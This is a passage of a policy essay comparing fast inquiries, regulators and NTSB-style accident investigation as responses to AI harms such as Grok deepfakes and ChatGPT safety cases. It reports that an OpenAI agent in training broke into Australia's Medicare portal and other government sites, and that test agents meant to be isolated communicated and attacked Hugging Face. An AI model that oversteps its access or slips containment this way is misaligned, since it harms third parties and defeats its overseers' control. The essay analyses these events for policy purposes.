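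The new limits also suggest that X was responding to legal pressure, because at least some of them applied only in places where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). If X had mainly been embarrassed, it would have had less reason to vary the limits by country. But Ofcom should not get all the credit, because California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and British ministers were criticising X almost daily.

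The limits also applied only to Grok's account on X, while people could reach the same chatbot through xAI's own app and website. In June a press investigation found that Grok's platform still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of those images could have been old, so this does not prove that Grok was still making new ones, but it does mean that the January announcement had not solved the problem.

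Ofcom has been slower to conclude its investigation of X than to open it. If it finds a breach, the law requires it to send X a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before making a final one, much as the chair of a public inquiry sends warning letters. Ofcom was still publishing updates on 14 October, 275 days after opening the investigation.

### The intervals compared

The table dates public exposure from the first widely reported account of each harm. Character.AI and OpenAI have separate rows for their teenage users because the two companies moved at such different speeds.

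| Case | Harm to exposure | Exposure to product change | Opening of investigation to findings | Likeliest cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Same day | 39 days | 583 days; later annulled | Loss of the Italian market |
| ChatGPT's training data in Canada | No single date of harm | At least 13 months | 1,128 days | Preliminary findings, perhaps with other pressures |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | 137 days | 34 days | No FTC findings before the change | The lawsuit and its press coverage |
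| Character.AI's under-18s | 237 days | Same day for the first safeguards; 399 days for the ban on open-ended chat | No FTC findings before the change | Cannot be separated |
| OpenAI's reports to police | 10 days | 6 days for the new promises; main rule already changed | Inquest announced with no date | Ministers, for the contact point; unknown for the main rule |
| Grok's images on X | At least 8 days | 13 days | Still issuing updates after 275 days | Threat to market access, with other pressures |

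Several of the starting points are debatable. If the harm at Tumbler Ridge began when OpenAI decided not to call the police, exposure took about eight months instead of ten days. The 13 months for Canada is a minimum, because testing ended in May 2024, the preliminary report came later, and OpenAI described the masking tool after that.

### Does only fast pressure work?

An investigation's findings came before the change only in the Canadian privacy case, and those findings were preliminary. In every other case, the company acted before any investigator had established what went wrong. The quick changes were often the easy ones, though, so this pattern does not show that slow investigations are a waste of time.

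In March 2023, the Garante complained that ChatGPT had no age checks and issued an emergency order. OpenAI responded quickly, but with a weak check: in April it began asking users to confirm their age, which a child can lie about. It announced a system for estimating ages only in September 2025, 901 days after the order and three weeks after the Raine family sued.

The fast regulators were also using powers that had taken years to create. In 2012, the European Commission proposed the privacy law behind the Garante's order, and the law took effect in 2018. British ministers promised online safety legislation in 2018, but Ofcom couldn't start enforcing the main duties until 2025. Canada had no law requiring companies to report threatening conversations to the police, as Global News noted, so its ministers could only threaten to write one. A slow inquiry can make later emergency orders possible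 if it leads to a law that grants the necessary powers.

These cases also make fast pressure look more effective than it is, because they are well known partly for having led to a change. The 404 Media story about Grok exposed a practice quickly but failed to stop it, and there are probably many similar cases that few people remember. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the table can show that companies sometimes move quickly, but not how often.

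Quick decisions are also a poor way to settle a conflict between two kinds of harm. Canada's privacy commissioners criticised OpenAI for collecting too much personal information, while other Canadian officials wanted it to tell the police more about what users say in private. Both demands are reasonable, but any lower threshold for reporting will expose some people to the police who were writing fiction or venting anger. A meeting two weeks after a mass shooting is a bad place to decide how many of those mistakes are acceptable, and investigators with more time could at least ask for figures on them.

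Slower rules can also reach more companies. X's fix in January 2026 covered one chatbot's account on one platform. In September, eight months after the Grok story broke, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Someone still has to check whether a change lasts, and in most of these cases the public has had to rely on the company's word. X has started sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag (Ofcom, 2026). Similar reports on Grok's images, backed by Ofcom's own tests, would show whether the January limits had held.

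## What did the fast AI inquiries of 2026 achieve?

OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October 2026. A week later, a House of Commons committee questioned four AI developers in London. Both committees published reports on AI in November. A slower British committee had reported on AI and human rights in September, and South Australia had just started a royal commission. The table compares the four inquiries as they stood in early December.

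| Inquiry | Length | Powers | Evidence | Output | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Select Committee on AI (Australia) | 96 days at most | Can summon witnesses and documents, with little reach abroad | Hearings in Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, including OpenAI and Anthropic | A letter of early advice, then more than 40 recommendations | OpenAI's testimony; perhaps some influence on the new regulator |
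| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (UK) | 36 days from its AI security hearing; seven months with earlier evidence | Can summon witnesses and documents, with weak sanctions | Former AI company staff, four developers, officials | A report on ten gaps, the first of a series | Perhaps some influence on the prime minister's statement of 30 November |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights (UK) | About 14 months | Much the same, but it may not consider individual cases | Testimony and submissions on AI and rights | One report | Too early to judge |
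| South Australian royal commission | Nine months, to July 2027 | Can compel witnesses and documents | Still to come | None yet | None yet |

### A breach by a model the public never used

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on the 23rd at the United Nations in New York, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

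OpenAI apologised on 29 September and explained that the agent was an internal model in training, without all the safeguards on the company's public products. The model therefore had no release or retirement date. An inquiry that examined only the products on sale, or a count of releases, would have missed it.

Both houses of Parliament voted on 20 August to set up the joint committee, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) told their law firm's business clients in *From patchwork to playbook*. This was more than a month before the public knew about the breach, and the vote was not a response to it. Partly by luck, the committee already had members, a deadline and a programme of hearings when the news broke. SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) that OpenAI had agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He testified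 13 days after Albanese's disclosure. By comparison, the British inquiries in the National Audit Office's sample began at least four years after the first incident.

Kwon began with an apology and told the committee that OpenAI's models had visited Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to" during training and evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's reporting. By 10 October the company had notified Australia about a sixth government site. It also admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

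The main change Kwon described was extra monitoring during training. Staff can now stop the training if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon also said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents to the Australian government.

The committee probably did not cause the new monitoring. OpenAI already had reason to watch its models more closely after one broke into a government health portal, and it had promised to do better a week before the hearing. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* presents the changes as an attempt to win back the confidence of Australian officials and consumers. The committee did get the company to describe the changes in public and take a position on mandatory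 reporting.

OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays and worries within the government as well. The prime minister's department (PM&C) also set up a separate "rapid review" of how the government would handle an AI-driven cyber incident, according to the review's *Terms of Reference*. At least two bodies were therefore working on the problem: the committee and this review, which reported to the people who would have to fix it.

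### How much credit the Australian committee deserves

On the night of 12 October, 53 days after Parliament created it, the committee sent Albanese more than six pages of early advice. Several recommendations came directly from the breach. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give Australian security agencies early access to those models. The committee also wanted an immediate review of the protections on government data.

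The committee also advised that Australian creators should control the use of their work and be paid for it, and that the government should invest more in the country's own AI infrastructure, though these subjects had little to do with the breach. It proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and quickly review new regulation when needed.

Albanese had already promised part of this in his July speech, five weeks before the committee existed, when he said artists would have control over the use of their work. The committee could press him to keep that promise but could hardly claim credit for it.

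The new regulator is harder to attribute to the committee. Albanese announced it on 10 November, 29 days after the letter. The mandatory reporting and independent evaluation that came with it are close to what the committee had asked for, and the government could now point to OpenAI's public agreement on reporting. But the breach had given ministers enough reason to act, so the committee may only have influenced the details or made the decision easier.

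The final report came too late to influence that announcement. The committee's deadline was 30 November, but it had finished by the 24th, when Dynamic Business described more than 40 recommendations. One was for an AI safety regulator, which the committee noted Albanese had already announced. Others would promote investment in data centres, reserve computing capacity for domestic use and set conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The committee also wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools, because it had heard that staff often feel managers impose the tools on them.

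The proposal for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI looks more like the committee's own idea. It appeared in the October letter and the final report, but apparently not in Albanese's July speech or November announcement. The government has not yet accepted it. The government took 16 months to respond to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI, and a similar delay would push its response to this inquiry into 2028.

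Even so, the early letter gave ministers advice while they could still use it to design the regulator. The final report in November would have come too late for that. Jonathon Duniam, an opposition senator and the committee's deputy chair, warned that Australia had limited time to set its own terms before technology companies or foreign powers set them.

### Ten gaps in British law

In the United Kingdom, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started from a more general worry about AI safety. In September it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a hearing and published some of the questions it might ask (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). These included whether the law should require safety testing before a company releases a model, and whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such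 as signs that humans might be losing control.

It was a good moment for a committee to offer advice, because the government had not decided what it wanted. In a letter of 23 September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). After the hearing on 13 October, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government still did not know how or when it would act.

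Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first at the hearing and explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of the four developers. It then heard from government officials and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. The next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee announced an inquiry that would stay open, track what companies and ministers had promised, and return to unanswered questions.

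The first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing. Members had agreed the text on 10 November, so there were only four weeks between the hearing and the finished draft. The report identifies ten gaps in the British system:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and how much risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal power to get access to models.
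3. Nobody independently verifies what companies claim about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on models that companies are training or using internally before release.
5. Companies do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or stop the use of a model.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse.
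9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to establish liability and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The fourth gap would cover a model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The eighth matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot take back downloaded copies the way it can retire a model that runs only on its own computers.

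Much of the list stems from the AI Security Institute's dependence on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot insist on seeing a model before release or make a company act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee proposed combining five approaches: specific laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It also asked ministers for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

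The committee's finding of ten gaps, like other findings about missing powers, should still hold after the next few model releases. The committee could work so quickly partly because finding that a legal power does not exist takes far less time than finding out why a model did something. The need for new powers was also familiar, since the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto.

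The 36 days also leave out earlier work. The Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, reported that it began taking evidence on AI and the future of work in April, with the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall as its first witnesses. Members had reached question 237 by the final session, with three ministers, on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* cites the April evidence on Britain's chance to export AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. The report took 218 days from that first session. A committee that had never studied AI would probably have found it harder to write a report in four weeks.

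Byrne has already claimed some influence for the report. On 30 November, when it was 12 days old, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of select committees. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne wrote that the report had set out many of the principles that Burnham "picked up". The report had called for an international convention, and according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

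But Burnham gave another source for his concern, a letter from the AI Security Institute that had arrived the day before. The part he read out warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The principle of human control is also so widely shared that he could have taken it from almost anyone. A bill giving the institute a legal right to test models before release would be much better evidence that the committee had changed policy. By custom, the government should reply to the report by mid-January 2027.

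### A slower committee and a royal commission

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry in July 2025. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out on 14 September, nine days before the Medicare breach became public, so it does not cover the breach, which soon dominated the Australian hearings.

The human rights committee had looked more closely at people already affected by AI systems. It heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, systems that profile prisoners in ways that affect ethnic minorities most, and facial recognition in public places. It also heard about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, so they may never complain.

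The committee concluded that existing law was patchy and that no single body coordinated AI regulation. Developers could too easily pass legal responsibility to the companies using their systems, even though these are often smaller and less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wanted a new law and an oversight body "with teeth", covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). At one session, a member had asked the government about criticism that its AI plan put innovation ahead of effective regulation (UK Parliament transcript).

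The two British reports overlap on regulation and liability, although one took about 14 months and the other came out 36 days after its main hearing. The extra year may not have added much to the conclusions about missing laws. It was probably more useful for examining harms to prisoners, workers and others who would have been easy to overlook in a hearing about the most advanced models.

Even with 14 months, the human rights committee could not have investigated the Medicare breach as an accident inquiry might. Its remit excludes individual cases, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' description of its powers. It can use many people's experiences to show that the law is failing, but it cannot rule on what happened to any one of them.

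South Australia has chosen a more formal inquiry. On 1 October its government published the terms of reference for a royal commission led by a former judge and two technology experts, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). The commission will examine the challenges, risks and benefits of AI until July 2027.

Nine months is short for a royal commission, especially on such a broad subject. The commission can compel evidence within Australia, but will probably struggle to enforce a summons against an executive in California. It may get more evidence from schools, hospitals and police forces, which the states run. Those services hold their own records of how they use AI, and the state government could act on the commission's findings.

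### What speed cost

The fast inquiries had little chance to check what the companies told them. Kwon described OpenAI's new monitoring, but testimony alone cannot show whether it works. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but the company chose how to search, and an outsider would need the transcripts to check the result.

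More time would not necessarily have given the inquiries access to AI companies' systems. Canada's privacy commissioners spent three years investigating ChatGPT, and OpenAI still refused to let them examine its systems. The Australian committee's proposal to put independent experts inside AI companies would address this problem more directly than a later deadline.

The British committee's order of witnesses was a way to test companies' claims with fewer resources. Former employees know things that an outside expert may not, and the companies had to respond to them the same day. But people who resigned in protest may be more critical than colleagues who stayed, and their knowledge becomes more outdated with each release. The committee would still need documents to settle disagreements between former employees and the companies.

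In the Guardian the next day, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called it disappointing that the Australian members "didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not sent it those questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

Duniam had a point, because committee members are not AI specialists and depend on outsiders to tell them which points to press. But preparing for a hearing is the committee's job, and it heard Kwon on 6 October, more than two weeks before Walsh. The British committee heard critics first, and the same order in Sydney might have led members to ask some of the questions Walsh wanted. The committee also had to settle for OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry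 on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not appear.

A more serious complaint was about the committee's independence. David Pocock, an independent senator, said the prime minister's office had checked and marked up the letter of early advice before the committee sent it. The Australian Associated Press saw the marked copy. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). Pocock worried that the chair was left no time to consider changes and that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose".

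Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chaired the committee, and Duniam both insisted that it was working independently. Briskey said the committee had reached consensus on the letter, even though not every member agreed with the overall approach, and called its work an effort at "getting above politics". Duniam's support is some evidence of the committee's independence, since an opposition senator has little reason to help the government write its own advice.

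Still, this was a bad way to handle the draft. The chairs of British inquiries send warning letters to the people they intend to criticise, under known rules. In Australia, an adviser to the person receiving the advice commented on the recommendations in private. The vetting also makes the committee's influence harder to judge. If the government later follows the letter's recommendations, that may be partly because the prime minister's office had already said which ones it could accept.

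Darcie Newland, who works on gender-based violence policy at the Working with Women Alliance, argued that the committee had given AI companies "free rein to advertise at a parliamentary hearing". Her article, *AI Select Committee*, appeared in The Point, a publication of the Australia Institute think tank. Newland was more concerned about harms that, she said, the members had not asked about. AI already helps people make child abuse material and sexualised images of women they know, and it reproduces discrimination in hiring and housing.

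The charge of advertising seems too strong, because OpenAI opened the hearing with an apology. It also conceded that it had mishandled the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. Newland's criticism of the questions is more persuasive. The committee had three months to cover all of AI, and a dramatic breach that had just become public naturally took up much of the attention. Briskey and Duniam's defence of the committee's independence did not address this criticism. But the committee did not ignore present harms altogether, since its final report covered pay for creators and the treatment of workers.

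The Australian committee also tried to cover too much. It made more than 40 recommendations in about three months, while the 2024 Senate inquiry made 13 in eight months. In Recommendation 44, the committee asks the government to work with unions and industry so that organisations and their workers benefit from AI's productivity gains, especially in small and medium-sized businesses. This is so vague that a minister could reasonably claim to have carried it out after holding a few workshops.

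## Do accident investigators offer a faster model?

The Australian committee could question OpenAI within two weeks of learning about the Medicare breach because Parliament happened to have set it up already. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is permanent, so nobody has to appoint a chair or find an office after a crash. It investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and serious accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. Its investigators are on call around the clock, and it had 416 staff in September 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

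The NTSB tries to finish a full investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to its guide, *The Investigative Process*. The British inquiries in the National Audit Office's sample took an average of 40 months. Even in the NTSB's shorter time, several model versions could be released and replaced. The bigger difference is how early the NTSB publishes facts and warnings.

### From the crash to the final report

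US aviation rules require an operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately, and to preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge of them. After a major accident, the NTSB sends a "go-team" of specialists, who usually spend four to ten days at the scene. They split into groups that cover subjects such as weather, maintenance records and human performance.

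The NTSB then lets organisations involved in the accident, such as an airline, a manufacturer or a union, join the investigation as "parties". Their experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator. The parties help to establish the facts, but only the NTSB analyses those facts and decides the cause. According to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), lawyers and press officers may not attend the team's evening meetings, and parties may not release information about the investigation without approval. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published details of the investigation, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

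This system lets a small agency borrow expertise, but it carries some risk. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded near New York in 1996, Boeing told investigators that it had no studies of whether vapour in the centre fuel tank could ignite. The investigators later learned of one, on the military version of the 747.

The NTSB publishes a preliminary report about a month after an accident, with facts from the scene but no finding of cause, according to its *Media Resources* page. It can recommend changes before the final report. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace, and the transport secretary acted on them at once, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The investigation ended about a year after the crash. Of the 131 recommendations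 the NTSB made in 2025, 14 were urgent.

At the end of a major investigation, NTSB staff draft a report, and the board, which normally has five members, votes on the cause and the recommendations. The transport secretary has 90 days to reply to any recommendation addressed to the department. Staff then follow each recommendation until they can close it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page. A British inquiry has normally disbanded by then.

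### No blame and no orders

The NTSB looks for an accident's probable cause but does not decide who is legally at fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to treat investigators as opponents. The people involved may still see little difference between cause and fault, since the probable cause may be something one identifiable person did.

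The NTSB also cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations. It depends on regulators to make them mandatory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the aviation rules, and its counterpart for cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can force a recall. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine the regulators too.

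### Uber changed its test cars before the findings

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car using Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking down towards a mobile phone.

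Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed on 20 December, its software allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which the earlier version had not, and no longer held back emergency braking when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, put a second person in each car, installed a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and set up a separate safety department.

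The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019, 611 days after the crash and 11 months after Uber had resumed testing. Investigators had already told Uber about safety problems as they found them, but the company was also acting on an internal assessment and an outside review that it had commissioned, so the NTSB was not solely responsible for the changes Uber made.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the old and new software separately. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide.

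The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Only one of its six recommendations was addressed to Uber, asking it to finish introducing a system for managing safety risks. The other five asked NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state vehicle agencies to bring about proper checks on companies' safety plans. Because these five concerned the rules for testing, no software update could make them obsolete. NHTSA (2020) replied in writing within 86 days, while the Australian government took 16 months to answer the Senate's AI report.

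### Tesla did not answer

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the car's driver. That September, while the NTSB was still investigating, Tesla changed the software to give earlier warnings to drivers who took their hands off the wheel.

The NTSB took this change into account but did not think it solved the problem. In September 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for, and to find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB's chairman complained that Tesla had not responded in 881 days. His successor repeated the complaint in 2021.

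NHTSA had the power that the NTSB lacked, but was slow to use it. It examined Autopilot after the Florida crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another investigation in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis.

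The recall came over six years after the 2017 recommendations and addressed much the same concern. The recommendations probably did not cause it, because NHTSA had gathered its own evidence from hundreds of crashes. But the finding about inattentive drivers was still relevant after years of software updates. In April 2024 NHTSA began checking whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update.

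### Waymo's fix and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has faced the same question about a fix. Its cars had been driving past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off. In its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

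Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. The faulty software was therefore gone 89 days after its release date, well before an NTSB investigation could have finished. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles came on 10 December, after all of them had received the new software.

But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped driving there at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

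The NTSB started its own investigation in January 2026, with Waymo and the school district as parties. The first facts it published concerned an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

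These facts came out 50 days after the incident. An investigator who compared only the software before and after the November fix could have missed the remote assistant's mistake. AI investigators face the same risk, because the people, instructions and tools around a model can cause a failure that looks like the model's own.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both statements can be true if a later change solved the problem, but a lack of citations does not prove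 that there were no violations.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving safety, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. His *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* also discussed what could make children safer in the meantime. The NTSB cannot take Waymo's cars off the road while it investigates.

### A safety board for computer breaches

In 2021, US President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, to review major computer security breaches. The board brought together officials and private experts, but it had no permanent investigators and could not compel evidence.

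Its best-known review was of Microsoft. In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen digital key to break into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The State Department noticed the breach in June. The government announced the review on 11 August and published the report on 2 April 2024, 235 days later.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained it. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation, which it later realised it could not support. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

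That correction is the change most clearly due to the board. Microsoft had begun a company-wide security programme in November 2023, five months before the report. In May 2024 it expanded the programme, saying it was incorporating the board's recommendations, and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. By then, Russian hackers had also broken into Microsoft's own email, which gave the company another strong reason to act.

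The review was faster than most public inquiries, and its criticism of Microsoft's culture was still useful when it came out. But in January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the homeland security department's advisory committees, including the board's. That stopped the board's investigation into how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks.

### Do investigators' recommendations fare better?

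The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and has closed 82 per cent of them as "acceptable". About 7 per cent were still open in September 2025, and it had closed the remaining 11 per cent or so in some other way. By contrast, the Thirlwall Inquiry's lawyers could confirm that about 22 per cent of the recommendations they reviewed had taken effect, and the Australian study found that 48 per cent had been carried out in full.

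The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The NTSB grades the responses to its own recommendations and can accept an alternative to what it asked for. It also follows up for years, whereas the Thirlwall Inquiry's lawyers counted only what they could find in public documents. Many NTSB recommendations are narrow, such as a change to a part or a training manual, while a public inquiry may ask ministers to reorganise a health service.

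The average also hides some persistent refusals. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by student and professional journalists, found that nearly a quarter of NTSB recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or in a replacement recommendation after another crash. Six months after making 50 recommendations about the Washington collision, the NTSB praised Congress for its progress but complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed.

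Even so, the NTSB has two advantages that other inquiries could copy. It employs people to press for replies to its recommendations, and it addresses each recommendation to a named body that can carry it out. Neither was enough with Tesla, a private company with no duty to reply.

### What carries over to AI

AI has already had something close to an accident investigation. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Some 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it, but could not identify its source. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the company published a technical report,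 and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. These reports replaced the first account, which had attributed the incident to a single system.

The investigation was quick, and it gave the public facts about the agents' behaviour that they would not otherwise have had. But the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, had no legal power to demand evidence, so they depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The incident also suited this kind of investigation because it had a victim, a date and detailed logs.

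Many other AI harms have none of these. A hiring tool that slightly favours one group may affect thousands of applicants, none of whom can see the pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a failure that recurs, or that does a little harm to each of many people, should count as one incident or many. It cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The table compares aviation, where the NTSB's methods work best, with AI.

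| | US aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event visible? | Usually | Sometimes only in data from many users |
| Must the company report it? | Yes, immediately | Only for some incidents, in some places |
| Must it preserve the evidence? | Yes | No settled rule |
| Do near misses get reported? | Yes, through established systems | No widely adopted system |
| Can a regulator halt operations? | Yes, the FAA can ground aircraft | Rarely under AI-specific law |

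Existing reporting laws have gaps. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. The definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The agent that entered the Medicare portal is not known to have hurt anyone, so the breach might not have qualified. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents, but its definition leaves out near misses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

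Preserving the evidence is even harder. Investigators would need the model version, its instructions, the tools it could use and the record of what it did, and a developer may alter or delete any of these in the normal course of business. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found that none fully specified what a company must preserve when it stops a system, and only seven contained binding requirements about stopping at all. An AI board that found an urgent danger might therefore have no regulator like the FAA to turn to.

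Some of the difficulty lies in choosing which cases to investigate. The NTSB can investigate recurring problems as well as crashes, and it took up the Austin school bus incidents even though no car had hit anyone. An AI board could likewise examine a pattern of complaints about a chatbot, if someone had collected them.

### Proposals for an AI investigation body

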